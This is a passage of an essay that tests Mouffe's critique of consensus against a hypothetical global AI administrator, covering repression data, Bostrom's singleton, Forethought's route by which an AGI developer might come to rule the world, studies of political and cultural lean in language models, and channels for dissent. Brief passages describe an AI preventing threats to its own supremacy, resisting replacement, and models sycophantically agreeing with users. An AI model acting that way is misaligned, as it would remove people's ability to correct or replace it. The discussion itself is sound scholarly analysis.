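Heavy repression seems to shorten the lives of terrorist groups in non-democracies but lengthen them in democracies. In *Repression Hurts*, Daxecker and Hess followed 539 groups from 1976 to 2006. In democracies, going from low to high repression raised a group's expected life from about 13 years to 21. In non-democracies, it cut expected life from about 25 years to 13. They argue that a democratic government that uses harsh methods loses legitimacy and therefore the public's help, whereas citizens of an autocracy already obey mainly out of fear. Their estimate for non-democracies is for a country at −3 on the scale, a partly open regime, so it is weaker evidence about the most closed ones.

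Ideology also matters. In one of Daxecker and Hess's models, religious groups had an expected life of about 38 years, compared with 13 for other groups. If beliefs affect how long people fight, they may also affect whether people start, so two groups with the same channels for dissent may behave quite differently.

This evidence counts against the simple version of premise 4. Mouffe could reply that repression only delays violence, and sometimes it does. Syria had few terrorist attacks for most of the period that Gaibulloev and colleagues studied, then fell into a civil war that killed hundreds of thousands of people. Daxecker and Hess suggest that Egypt's repression won a ceasefire from one Islamist organisation but may also have contributed to Hosni Mubarak's overthrow in 2011. But most communist governments in eastern Europe gave up power in 1989 with little bloodshed after forty years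 of suppressing opposition. Counts of terrorist attacks also leave out what a government does to its own people, so a low count is a poor measure of peace in a country like North Korea.

### When the main parties agree

Mouffe blames the rise of the radical right in democracies on agreement between the main parties. Thaler describes the success of radical-right parties as Mouffe's favourite example of the violence that consensus can unintentionally produce.

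Austria fits Mouffe's account well. The Social Democrats and the conservative People's Party governed together from 1987 to 2000, and the Freedom Party's share of the vote rose from about 10 per cent in 1986 to 27 per cent in 1999. Germany fits it less well. Its two largest political groupings governed together from 2005 to 2009, and no radical-right party came close to winning seats. They governed together again from 2013, and in 2017 the Alternative for Germany entered parliament with 12.6 per cent of the vote. By then about a million asylum seekers had arrived, which may explain the party's rise better than the coalition does.

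In the United States, Republicans and Democrats had been moving apart for decades before Donald Trump won the presidency in 2016. Mouffe could answer that the leaders of both parties had long agreed on free trade, which Trump attacked. But if agreement on one large issue counts as convergence, almost every democracy has it, and it can't explain why the radical right does well in some and badly in others. These cases show only that convergence probably helps such parties when voters already care about something the main parties won't discuss.

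They also concern votes, whereas premise 4 is about violence, so they don't supply the evidence that Mouffe's example of violence within a country needs. People who vote a radical-right party into parliament have found a channel for their dissent, but that channel doesn't always prevent violence. The Progress Party, which wanted much stricter limits on immigration, was the second-largest party in Norway's parliament from 2005. Anders Breivik, a former member, killed 77 people in 2011, though one man's case proves little about a whole society.

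### One dominant power and war

Two political scientists have drawn opposite conclusions from the years after 1990 about whether war worldwide depends on polarity, the number of great powers.

William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that American dominance was both durable and peaceful. No other state was strong enough to fight the United States for world leadership, a kind of rivalry that had been an important source of earlier conflicts. Weaker states did better to side with the United States than to oppose it. The United States could also settle their quarrels, because once it took a side everyone knew who would win.

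Nuno Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, accepts that a world with only one great power can't have a war between great powers, but he expects wars of other kinds. A small state threatened by a great power can look to another for protection if there are several, but in a unipolar world it has nobody to turn to. Because it can't be sure the dominant power will leave it alone, it may build up its weapons, and the dominant power may attack to stop it. If the dominant power withdraws instead, other states may fight among themselves. His account of the small state without a protector is close to Mouffe's case for premise 5, though he is writing about governments rather than dissenters of every kind, as she is.

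By Monteiro's count, great powers spent 18 per cent of their years at war with other states under multipolarity (1816 to 1945), 16 per cent under bipolarity (1946 to 1989) and 59 per cent under unipolarity. The last figure covers only the United States, which was at war for 13 of 22 years, fighting over Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

The percentages are for each great power, not the world, so the comparison is less striking than it looks. The multipolar period had about six great powers at a time. If each was at war in 18 per cent of years, and their wars were unrelated, at least one would have been at war in about 70 per cent of years. They often fought in the same wars, so the true figure is lower, but 18 per cent still understates how often some great power was fighting. A year of the Kosovo campaign also counts the same as a year of the Second World War, and the colonial wars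 in which European powers conquered much of Africa and Asia are left out.

Wohlforth (2012), in *Article Review 17*, called Monteiro's measure "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". He noted that those two counterinsurgencies accounted for well over 90 per cent of the casualties and costs of American wars since 1990. He considered the period the most peaceful since the modern system of states emerged in the seventeenth century, whether measured by the number of wars, the number of people killed, or the chance that any one person would die in organised violence. Terhalle (2011), in *Is Unipolarity Peaceful?*, also thought unipolarity more peaceful than theorists predict, and objected that Monteiro neglected domestic politics when he explained which countries the dominant power attacks.

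Wohlforth is more convincing about how violent the world was in those two decades. Monteiro better explains why the strongest state fought so often, and Wohlforth praises that part of his work. Neither can show that polarity itself caused what happened, because the modern system has had only one unipolar period, which also had nuclear weapons, more democracies and more peacekeeping.

### Violence as American dominance weakened

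Wohlforth's description of a remarkably peaceful world is now out of date. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), which presents the latest figures from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, reports 65 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since records began in 1946. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2025) reports 61 in 2024 and 59 in 2023. Thirteen of the 2025 conflicts were wars, defined as conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year, the most wars since 1992. Conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, also a record. OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) reports that organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, up from 187,000 the year before.

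The record number of conflicts is partly due to there being more countries, since the United Nations has more than three times as many members as in 1946. That doesn't explain the rise since 2023. The world became more violent as American dominance weakened, whereas it should have become calmer if a single dominant power were the main cause of violence.

This is evidence, though not strong evidence, against a simple version of Mouffe's argument. A few conflicts account for most of the deaths. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, and *Conflict trends* (Rustad 2026) names the bombardment of Gaza and the massacre at El Fasher in Sudan as the other main causes. The Sudanese war is a struggle for control of one country and is at most loosely connected to the number of great powers. The deadliest year in recent decades was 1994, when the genocide in Rwanda took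 place and American dominance was near its height. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) also includes the United States, the dominant power, among the countries in the linked Middle Eastern conflicts of 2025.

It is also unclear what kind of order the world now has. Toft, in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity*, thinks unipolarity has given way to two powers, not to many. Mouffe's order also requires regional powers to accept one another's legitimacy, not just to divide power. Vladimir Putin, by contrast, published an essay in 2021 calling Russians and Ukrainians one people and sent his army into Ukraine the next year. Mouffe can fairly say that nobody has tried her order, but then violence during or after the unipolar years can't show whether it would be safer.

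### What predicts violence best

A recent loss of power is one of the strongest predictors of rebellion. In the 2010 study by Cederman and colleagues, a group whose position had fallen within the previous two years was about five times as likely to rebel as a group with a share in government. In Iraq in 2003, for example, the American occupation authority dissolved the army and barred senior members of the ruling party from public jobs. Many Sunni Arabs, who had held a large share of military and public jobs, lost their positions within weeks, and some former officers joined the insurgency. They were resisting an occupation as well as a loss of power, so it is hard to separate the two causes in this case.

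Wimmer and colleagues found that violent infighting became more likely when many rival elites shared one government. The evidence therefore best supports a narrower version of premise 4 than Mouffe's. Discrimination and a recent fall from power make rebellion more likely, especially for large groups in poor countries. But including everyone does not guarantee peace, and some regimes suppress opposition for a long time without facing much violence from it.

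Research on polarity has no comparable result, and its findings concern a world of independent states. Monteiro says his theory would no longer apply if one power could control how all other states behaved abroad, and a global AI administrator would control far more than that. Neither his warlike unipolar world nor Wohlforth's peaceful one is therefore a good model for a world under such an administrator. It would govern the world much as a government governs a country, so the evidence about groups inside states is more relevant.

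On that evidence, the beginning would probably be the most dangerous time. Every national government would lose power at once, and some would have large armies and populations that shared their anger. The comparison is rough, because the groups in the data lost power to other people in their own country, and often the state was too weak to stop them from fighting. An AI administrator might be strong enough to keep people from rebelling without giving them any channel for dissent. The low level of terrorism in strict autocracies is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

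## Could a global AI administrator be neutral?

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single agency at the top that has two powers. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. An AI administrator that could stop every rebellion would have the first power.

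Bostrom leaves open what kind of agency a singleton is. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a machine far more intelligent than any human. Like a liberal state, it could also contain many people and groups with their own goals, and its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide what it does.

A single global agency might not need a ruler. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, Bostrom would count them as one agency. That would be an exception to premise 1, Mouffe's claim that every order rests on power and excludes others, because nobody would have lost. But the 60,000 people in the valley and the 40 million who need the dam would have to agree about the land, and if people agreed about such things, they would have little need for an administrator to decide them.

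A singleton also lacks some safeguards that exist among states. Bostrom notes that when one state ruins its economy, its people can emigrate, its rivals may overtake it, and its reformers can copy more successful countries. A singleton has no neighbours, so people living under one whose values were not neutral would find it hard to show that another way of governing worked. Bostrom thinks a good singleton might keep different societies inside itself to reduce this danger.

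### Three kinds of administrator

AI administrators could differ in how much they decide. An "executor" would carry out aims that human institutions had set. A "sovereign" would also choose the aims. A "watchman" would enforce a few background limits, such as a ban on war, and leave people to govern themselves within those limits. Bostrom describes a machine of this last kind, a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" that people might hardly notice in daily life. A watchman is a borderline case of a global AI administrator. It would make few decisions, but they would include who may use force, which is among the most important things any government decides.

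Suppose a world parliament tells an executor to halve deaths from malnutrition in ten years. The parliament has excluded other uses of the money, so premise 1 holds. Premise 2, that a unified order presents one model as the only rational one, need not hold, because members who wanted the money for schools can say so and try to win the next vote. But the parliament has probably not said whether the executor should start with the hungriest regions or those where aid is cheapest, or whether it may break up inefficient family farms. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that nobody can specify an AI system's objective completely and correctly. An executor would make many political choices while filling in the gaps, and people might mistake these for technical choices.

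A sovereign fits both premises more closely. It would choose one set of aims out of many, and if it chose them because it had concluded they were correct, it would have reason to regard anyone who disagreed as mistaken. Premise 2 is still only likely to hold, because a sovereign could tell people that its aims were one reasonable choice among several.

A watchman's limits would favour some people over others, even though it looks the most neutral. A watchman that began work in 1945 with orders to prevent armed attacks on existing governments would have stopped the rebels in Algeria. Algeria was legally part of France at the time, and it won independence in 1962 after more than seven years of war. If the watchman's orders had been to disarm French troops and police as well, it might have ended French rule within weeks. Both sets of orders forbid violence, but only the second treats the force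 that keeps a government in place as violence. A watchman needn't claim that any way of life is best, so premise 2 applies only to its limits, but it would enforce those limits without exception.

### Who would build one

*AGI and World Government* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers how such a system might come to power without anyone planning a world government. It begins with the first organisation to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability at most tasks. That organisation would have to decide which written principles its AI should follow. By default, its governing board would have the last word wherever the principles were unclear. If AI then improved fast enough, the organisation might gain a large enough lead to disarm other countries and stop anyone else from catching up.

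A company's AI would by default answer to the company's chief executive, or to its board and largest shareholders. Forethought considers a company the least likely builder to end up governing the world, because its home government has far more force and could take it over. If a single state built the AI, other states could go to war with it or withhold components that chipmakers need. A consortium of states would be harder to stop, especially if it included the whole chip supply chain.

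Forethought tentatively prefers a consortium of democracies. Other countries would receive large benefits and guarantees of their sovereignty, but authoritarian ones would get little formal power. Forethought cites a survey in which 64 per cent of people across 24 countries called rule by a strong leader or the military a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join. It also argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people increases representation a hundred million times, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion increases it only about tenfold.

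This is a reasonable argument for guarding against dictatorship first. But it measures representation by counting people, while Mouffe is concerned with ways of life. Most of the world's people would also live under principles they had no part in writing. Premise 2 describes this plan fairly well, since the founders would withhold power from authoritarian countries because they consider democracy the better system. They may be right, but their AI would not be neutral between democracy and its alternatives.

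Forethought's proposal to make the first arrangement temporary is a better answer to Mouffe. The members would commit to renegotiating it after a set number of years, as governments did with the satellite organisation Intelsat. They would thereby admit that they could have arranged things otherwise, as Mouffe wants the rulers of any order to do. The plan would work only if they could still change the AI when the date came, and Bostrom warns that a singleton might be permanently stable.

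### The case for an impartial judge

Mouffe's "Reign of Reason" conceals the interests of human rulers, who mistake them for the interests of humanity. A company's AI could fit this description exactly if it ran the world for the shareholders while talking publicly about human welfare. But a well-made administrator might have no interests of its own to conceal, and her argument is most open to attack on this point.

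Such an administrator would belong to no nation, class or religion. It would have no relatives to favor and no election to win. It could work out how a tax would affect each of 8 billion people, which no finance ministry can do. Its makers could give it thousands of pairs of cases that differed only in the claimant's name, caste or passport, and check that it decided each pair the same way. Nobody can run that test on a human judge, who would remember the first case while deciding the second. LaCroix says that an AI has no inherent values, because people program whatever "values" it has. Bostrom adds that a singleton need not share the usual faults of large bureaucracies, such as rigidity and a tendency to expand their own powers.

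Many political conflicts are also less deep than Mouffe suggests. A farmer who loses a field because an official took a bribe mainly needs an honest official. Better planning can sometimes remove a conflict, for instance if the administrator finds a site for the dam where nobody lives.

All this makes a good case that an AI could be impartial, in the sense of applying the same rule to everyone. To be neutral, it would also need a rule that favoured no way of life over another. In 1961 the US Supreme Court upheld a Pennsylvania ban on many kinds of Sunday shopping, which Orthodox Jewish merchants had challenged because they already closed on Saturdays for religious reasons. Even if an impartial judge had enforced the ban on every shopkeeper in the state, those merchants would have lost a day's trade each week that their Christian competitors did not.

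Mouffe denies that political questions have "rational, impartial solutions". That seems too strong if "impartial" means only that the same rule applies to everybody. Her claim is much more plausible if "impartial" means neutral, because somebody has to choose the rule.

### Objectives, judgments and harms

Suppose a health budget can save either 1,000 people aged 80 or 400 people aged 20. An administrator will save the older group if its objective is to save the most lives, and the younger group if its objective is to save the most years of life. Neither objective depends on anyone's name, nationality or wealth, and medical evidence could not show which is correct.

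Letting people vote on the objective doesn't fully solve the problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) cites a similar result for setting an AI's aims by democratic representation, and argues that no single system can be aligned fairly with many groups at once. An administrator could avoid Arrow's result by comparing how much each outcome matters to different people, but people in the valley disagree about whether anyone can make that comparison.

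Developers also have to decide whose judgments to train an AI on. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) describes an unusually careful attempt, in which developers worked with 30 community organisations to teach an image model what makes a good public space. They reduced 634 concepts to six criteria, including safety and comfort. The resulting data set held 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images, which the developers turned into training targets by majority vote. In later tests, people preferred the new model's images to the old one's more often than the reverse, but neutral verdicts remained common. A neutral verdict may mean that two designs are equally good, that people disagree, or that a picture doesn't show enough to decide, and a method that needs a winner from each pair loses these distinctions.

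Mushkani argues that AI systems also fix what counts as a harm, a benefit or evidence. Residents may be able to challenge a system's rating of their street as unsafe, but not its use of a safety score to describe a street they also know as a refuge or a place of memory. Mushkani calls this "ontological flattening": the system turns a contested meaning into a fixed category and treats it as neutral. Any administrator would need categories. Mushkani accepts them if their makers explain them, record dissent and let the people affected appeal or revise them.

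### The values of current language models

Research on language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, shows what values such choices produce today. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work that compared five GPT models with national surveys and found their values closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. In later models, naming a country in the question improved the match for 71 to 81 per cent of countries but did not remove this lean.

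Models' answers to moral questions seem to depend little on where their makers are based. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (*Made-in China, Thinking in America*, 2025) gave ten American and ten Chinese models a moral questionnaire and 19 questions about whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable. They compared the answers with those of about 1,000 people for the questionnaire and 5,000 for the other questions, roughly half from each country. Models from both countries answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, made only a small difference.

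The same lean appears in personal advice. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, put ten dilemmas to three models on behalf of users from ten countries and scored 840 answers from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). The advice averaged 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers. The gap was 1.85 points in Nigeria and 0.82 in India, but in Japan the advice was 0.43 points less individualist. These figures are rough because two other language models did the scoring and agreed only moderately, and because the study compared advice on arranged marriage with survey answers about divorce.

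On politics, the maker's region does seem to matter. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in six languages, then asked each model how favourable its descriptions were. American models working in English gave more favourable descriptions of Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models working in Chinese mostly gave more favourable descriptions of Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This is compatible with Haslett and colleagues' results, since a model's answers can reflect American views on divorce while its descriptions favour Chinese leaders. Buyl and colleagues cite Mouffe when they suggest that ideological neutrality may be impossible.

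Governments can influence models they don't regulate. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, found that 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language documents in a large public training set closely matched text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24 per cent. They also asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions about China in Chinese and in English, and human judges found the Chinese-language answer more favourable to the government 75.3 per cent of the time.

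Waight and colleagues also put 4,941 questions about 37 countries to several models. The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers in its own language tended to favour its government, compared with their answers in English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for the newer GPT-5.5. The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, but the researchers also trained a small model on state-scripted news, and it became more favourable to the Chinese government. Mouffe holds that whatever looks objective in society bears traces of the exclusions that produced it. An American chatbot that learns from what remains after a censor in Turkmenistan removes criticism of the president is a fairly literal example.

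However, a model's opinions may not predict its decisions. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss policy questionnaire and found that they generally agreed most with left-wing parties. When eight leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums, most matched centrist parties best. GPT-5.4 sided with the majority of voters on 47 of them, although it may have seen many of the results in its training data. Grok voted yes only three times and Mistral eight times, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates.

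Barmettler likens the models to "cautious civil servants". This somewhat supports the case for an impartial AI judge, but caution favours people who benefit from present arrangements. For example, an administrator with Grok's habits would probably save the valley, leaving the 40 million people without the dam.

The answers also depend on the language of the question. Mistral gave consistent answers across Switzerland's four national languages on only half of the votes, compared with 98 per cent for GPT-5.4. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' exact political positions changed with the language, though their broad classification was fairly stable.

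Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 survey questions to four models in 13 combinations of language and country. Three of the models came closest to national opinion when they had to predict how a person from the country would answer. An administrator could learn what people value in this way without sharing their values. But even with prediction, the distance between GPT-5.4's answers and national opinion shrank by only about a fifth, and questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult.

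These studies are poor evidence of which way an administrator would lean, because it would have data, instructions and training that these chatbots lacked, and its makers could try to correct any lean they found. They are better evidence that a lean can arise without anyone intending it. Correcting a lean requires a target, and national opinion is an obvious candidate. Jeripity Venkata found the widest gap between chatbots and national opinion on whether a woman should continue her career after marriage. To close that gap in India, a model would have to advise Indian wives more often to give up their jobs. It would then agree better with the average Indian but take sides against wives who wanted to work.

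### Inside the welfare estimate

The administrator has to put a dollar figure on what the 60,000 people in the valley will lose. Suppose it asks each of them how much money they would accept for the land, and they all say no amount would be enough. Economists who use surveys to value things call such answers "protest responses" and often leave them out. The administrator does the same and bases its estimate on records of people displaced by earlier dams, with a generous allowance for grief. It arrives at $80,000 each, or $4.8 billion in all. The 40 million will gain $300 each, or $12 billion. The administrator offers each person in the valley $100,000 and approves the dam.

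The administrator decided the disputed question when it replaced "no sum" with $80,000. If it had taken the replies literally, no benefit to the 40 million could have outweighed them, and the same calculation would have rejected the dam. But taking the replies literally isn't neutral either, because it favours whoever already occupies the land and would let one person block any dam, railway or hospital.

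Greater intelligence would not help at this step. A more intelligent administrator could predict more exactly how many of the displaced would fall ill and how long they would grieve. The valley dwellers could accept all of these predictions and still object, because they hold that flooding the land would be wrong even if they all recovered within a year.

If the AI were an executor, the human parliament that voted for "the greatest welfare" might never learn how the system had handled the refusals. A sovereign AI would have chosen both the aim and the method. A watchman AI would leave the dam to a human government but stop the valley dwellers from fighting the construction crews. It would also stop the crews if its makers had classed flooding someone's home as an act of force.

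### An administrator that admits it is partial

The administrator could tell the valley dwellers that it had replaced their answers, and that a reasonable administrator might not have done so. According to Discover Magazine's *AI Systems Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators, Say Scientists*, Buyl and colleagues propose similar openness for today's models. They suggest that regulators require openness about design choices that may affect a model's ideology, rather than try to enforce neutrality.

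*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a model should mark the limits of its own perspective, point out conflicts of value, and change its position for good reasons, not merely under pressure. In small tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o often shifted towards agreement with the user but were poor at revising their answers on principle. A global AI administrator with the same weakness might give in to whoever complained longest.

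An administrator that accepted that reasonable people can refuse its offer would escape premise 2 as Mouffe states it. That would be a gain, because it would have less reason to treat those people as backward or evil. Mouffe would still not expect this to end the conflict. She criticises the German sociologist Ulrich Beck for thinking that antagonism fades once everyone doubts that they possess the truth. The valley example supports her, because the people there want to keep their land, and it would still be flooded even if the administrator had doubts.

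Mushkani similarly argues that disclosing how an AI system works does not by itself transfer authority. Political parties often admit their partiality, and their opponents can tolerate it partly because those parties may lose the next election, a risk that an AI administrator would not necessarily face.

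## Channels for dissent under a single AI administrator

If Mouffe's premise 3 is right and opposition to a unified order has no legitimate form, opponents of a global AI administrator would have no next election to wait for, as opponents of a governing party do. Some writers on algorithmic governance, the use of automated systems to steer society, take a similar view. *Dissecting the Algorithmic Leviathan* likens algorithmic governance to Hobbes's all-powerful sovereign, and *Erasing Agonism* (2026) argues that it suppresses contestation even further than that sovereign would. *The 'Algorithmic Leviathan' in Global Space* (2027), a paper due at a conference in January, describes how contestation could be suppressed without censorship. If algorithms satisfy each person's preferences separately, people have fewer occasions to argue in public about what to do.

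This may be a real tendency, but the same paper proposes a "Global Algorithmic Oversight Board" and more democratic participation across borders, so the loss of contestation is presumably not inevitable in its account. Whether a single AI order must lack legitimate channels for dissent depends on what counts as a legitimate channel.

### Four requirements

Mouffe gives no checklist, but her account of adversaries suggests that a legitimate channel for dissent has to meet four requirements:

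1. Dissenters may organise.
2. The authorities do not treat them as mistaken or dangerous merely because they dissent.
3. Dissenters can win.
4. They can change the aims of the order as well as the details.

The first requirement rules out a system in which each person complains alone and never learns who else has complained. The third requires a real chance of winning, though the win may take a long time. Britain's Labour Party lost four consecutive general elections before winning in 1997, and it was a legitimate opposition throughout. On the fourth, *Democracy as a Governance Algorithm* says that the governed must be able to interrupt and configure a system's operations. People who could change a pipeline's route but never question the need for it would have only part of that power.

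Disputes can meet the second requirement without being polite. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) points out that agonistic disputes can be heated. The requirement doesn't protect everyone, but Mouffe insists that people must be able to contest the line between legitimate and illegitimate opposition. Mushkani suggests a procedure for this, in which whoever excludes a claim identifies it, gives the reason, records who decided, and offers a way to appeal.

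### Asking people what they want

Consultation is the easiest channel to provide. A global AI administrator could interview all 8 billion people every month, each in their own language, and read every answer.

The administrator would then have to combine the answers, and current systems do this badly. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites a finding that summaries written by language models under-represent minority views and change with the order in which the model receives the contributions. Better models may fix that. A harder problem is that the answers to some questions don't contain the information the administrator needs. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that if each person compares two options once and the choices split evenly, the result looks the same whether everyone is nearly indifferent or half the population strongly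 prefers each option. Under fairly mild conditions, asking each person for two comparisons is enough to distinguish these cases.

Developers usually train a "reward model" to predict which answers people prefer, and it has to generalise from a limited set of features. The same survey reports that a simple reward model can rank one answer above another even when every person prefers the second, because that ranking fits the other comparisons better.

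*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) questions whether collecting preferences is as democratic as it sounds. It argues that in practice a model learns the preferences of whichever people the developers could afford to ask. Explicit written principles may be easier to contest, because people can at least read them.

But even a perfect consultation would leave the decision with the administrator. Mushkani distinguishes the chance to speak, which is all that consultation offers, from the right to decide, to stop something, or to get an answer from a named official.

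### Pluralistic alignment

Developers commonly combine many people's judgments into one score and train a model to maximise it. Researchers working on pluralistic alignment try to preserve the disagreement instead. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms of pluralistic alignment. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

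An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the "Overton window" of ideas that the public considers acceptable, presents every reasonable answer: expand car restrictions broadly, expand them with exemptions, or keep the present access for cars. A steerable model adopts a perspective on request, so a user can tell it to put access for people with limited mobility first and it will reason faithfully from that priority. A distributional model gives each answer as often as the population does. If 50 per cent of residents want broad expansion, 30 per cent expansion with exemptions and 20 per cent no change, its answers follow the same proportions.

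Each form requires a prior choice, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, which perspectives users may request, and which population the model should match. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if some evidence supports it or a significant share of people would agree with it. The 60,000 people in the valley are about 0.15 per cent of everyone the dam affects, so their view that the land has no price might not count as reasonable.

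A distributional model could ignore them with almost no loss of accuracy. If everyone else wanted the dam, a model that always answered "build it" would match public opinion to within 0.15 percentage points. Wu and Bodhwani show that even a perfect overall match can hide large errors. In their example, 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of an equally large group prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions still gets the overall figure of 50 per cent right, but is wrong about each group by 60 points.

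A steerable model would serve the people of the valley best, because it could put their case to the world better than they could. But all three forms concern what a model says, and an administrator also has to act. A chatbot can give three answers about whether to allow cars on a street, but the city must either allow them or ban them. Wu and Bodhwani accept that combining preferences into one can be useful when a system has to choose an action.

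### What aggregation hides

Several papers from 2026 argue that combining views conceals disagreement that people need to see. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge possible answers to 107 prompts, with three judges per prompt. For 79 per cent of the prompts, a majority approved of more than one answer. Training on a single winner would have discarded the other answers that most judges found acceptable. The sample is tiny, but this way of losing acceptable answers doesn't depend on sample size.

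Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, add that developers often filter out examples on which people disagree, treating them as noise. They gave four models 91 prompts that involved conflicting values, disagreement between groups or missing information. Only 13.7 per cent of the 364 responses recognised the difficulty and handled it properly, and including partial successes raises the figure to 27.2 per cent. Bao and colleagues want systems to pass unresolved conflicts to accountable human institutions. In the valley, the administrator would have to stop and ask somebody else when it reached the word "no".

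*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* describes how a model that agrees with each user may reflect the full range of opinion across a population while no individual ever meets an opposing view. Better averages wouldn't solve this problem. Such an administrator might tell the valley dwellers that it understood their attachment to the land and tell the 40 million that the dam was overdue. Both groups would feel heard without having argued with each other.

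Researchers who build pluralistic systems would answer some of this with a lottery. Suppose a third of voters rank a large dam first, a small dam second and no dam third; another third rank them small, none, large; and the rest rank them none, large, small. Then two-thirds prefer large to small, two-thirds prefer small to none, and two-thirds prefer none to large, so any single winner would be arbitrary. A "maximal lottery", a random choice that no rival option or lottery beats on average, gives each option a one-in-three chance here. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that the target then records the unresolved disagreement. But the lottery always picks an option that beats every other by majority vote, so if a dam had that support, the valley would certainly be flooded.

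Another answer is to stop looking for a single target. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* notes that different groups could each set their own. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) go furthest towards Mouffe, whom they cite, in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. They mostly work at Google DeepMind but write in a personal capacity. They reject the assumption that rational people would eventually agree on one ethics, and warn that one-size-fits-all alignment will "spark resistance". They want communities to adapt AI systems to their own norms, with authority spread over several centres.

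This is a good answer to the charge that pluralistic alignment is just a more elaborate average, but it also gives up much of what makes the administrator a single one. Leibo and colleagues are mainly interested in stability, which they say can come from coercion or inertia as well as from procedures that people accept. A quiet population with no means of changing anything could meet their standard of stability, but it would not satisfy Mouffe.

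### Appeals, elections and opt-outs

An appeal lets people challenge a particular decision before somebody who can overturn it. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) links contestable AI to Mouffe's agonistic pluralism and notes that people can contest a decision without fully understanding how a system reached it. That would matter if no human could follow the administrator's reasoning.

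Suppose the valley dwellers appeal to a human court that can order the administrator to redo its welfare estimate. To outweigh the dam's estimated benefit of $12 billion, they would have to show that they would lose more than $200,000 each, even though their case is that no price can be put on their loss. A court with wider powers could let them refuse the dam. In 2013 India's Supreme Court told village assemblies in the Niyamgiri hills to consider whether a planned bauxite mine would violate their rights, including their right to worship on the mountain. All twelve assemblies opposed the mine, and the government refused permission for it. But the court relied on a law that parliament had passed in 2006 to protect forest peoples, so the appeal made the government respect a change in aims that elected politicians had already made.

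If elected representatives set the AI administrator's aims, dissenters would have a way to change them. Erman and Furendal (2025), in *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that AI should arguably be under democratic control because it affects everyone, and ask what voters should control, who should vote, and how. An elected world parliament could direct an administrator that carried out aims set by others, but not a sovereign one that chose its own.

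In a world parliament with 1,000 seats, each member would represent 8 million people, so the valley would have less than a hundredth of a seat and would need allies. The World Commission on Dams estimated in 2000 that large dams had displaced between 40 and 80 million people. If as many people now feared the same fate, they could elect five to ten members, who might trade their votes on other matters for a rule that nobody may flood a community without its consent. This kind of bargaining is ordinary politics and could work, but it could also take ten years, by which time the valley might be under water. A later parliament couldn't bring back the village by repealing a law. The chance of winning later is therefore worth little to people who oppose an irreversible decision, unless they can also get it delayed.

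A local opt-out would let a community withdraw some matters from the administrator's control. If the valley could withdraw its land, it would win at once, without persuading anybody. The 40 million would then go without the dam, or offer the valley something other than money. They might reasonably feel that they now lacked a channel, since 60,000 people could block them indefinitely. The result also depends on who decides which unit may opt out. If the valley may, the dam fails, but if only the whole river basin may, the valley is a tiny minority again. Opting out works best when the effects stay local, and the effects of decisions about a river rarely do. Some matters can't be left to each locality at all, because a town that opted out of rules on dangerous pathogens could endanger everyone else.

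Finally, people might have a right to replace the administrator with another AI system or with human government. Germany's parliament can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor in the same vote, so that the country always has a government. Replacing an AI would require similar preparation, because if it ran every power grid and nobody else knew how to, voters could not safely use their right to replace it. Somebody would have to keep a second system ready, and perhaps let it govern a region for a few weeks each year to prove that it could.

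The table rates each channel on the assumption that it works as its designers intend.

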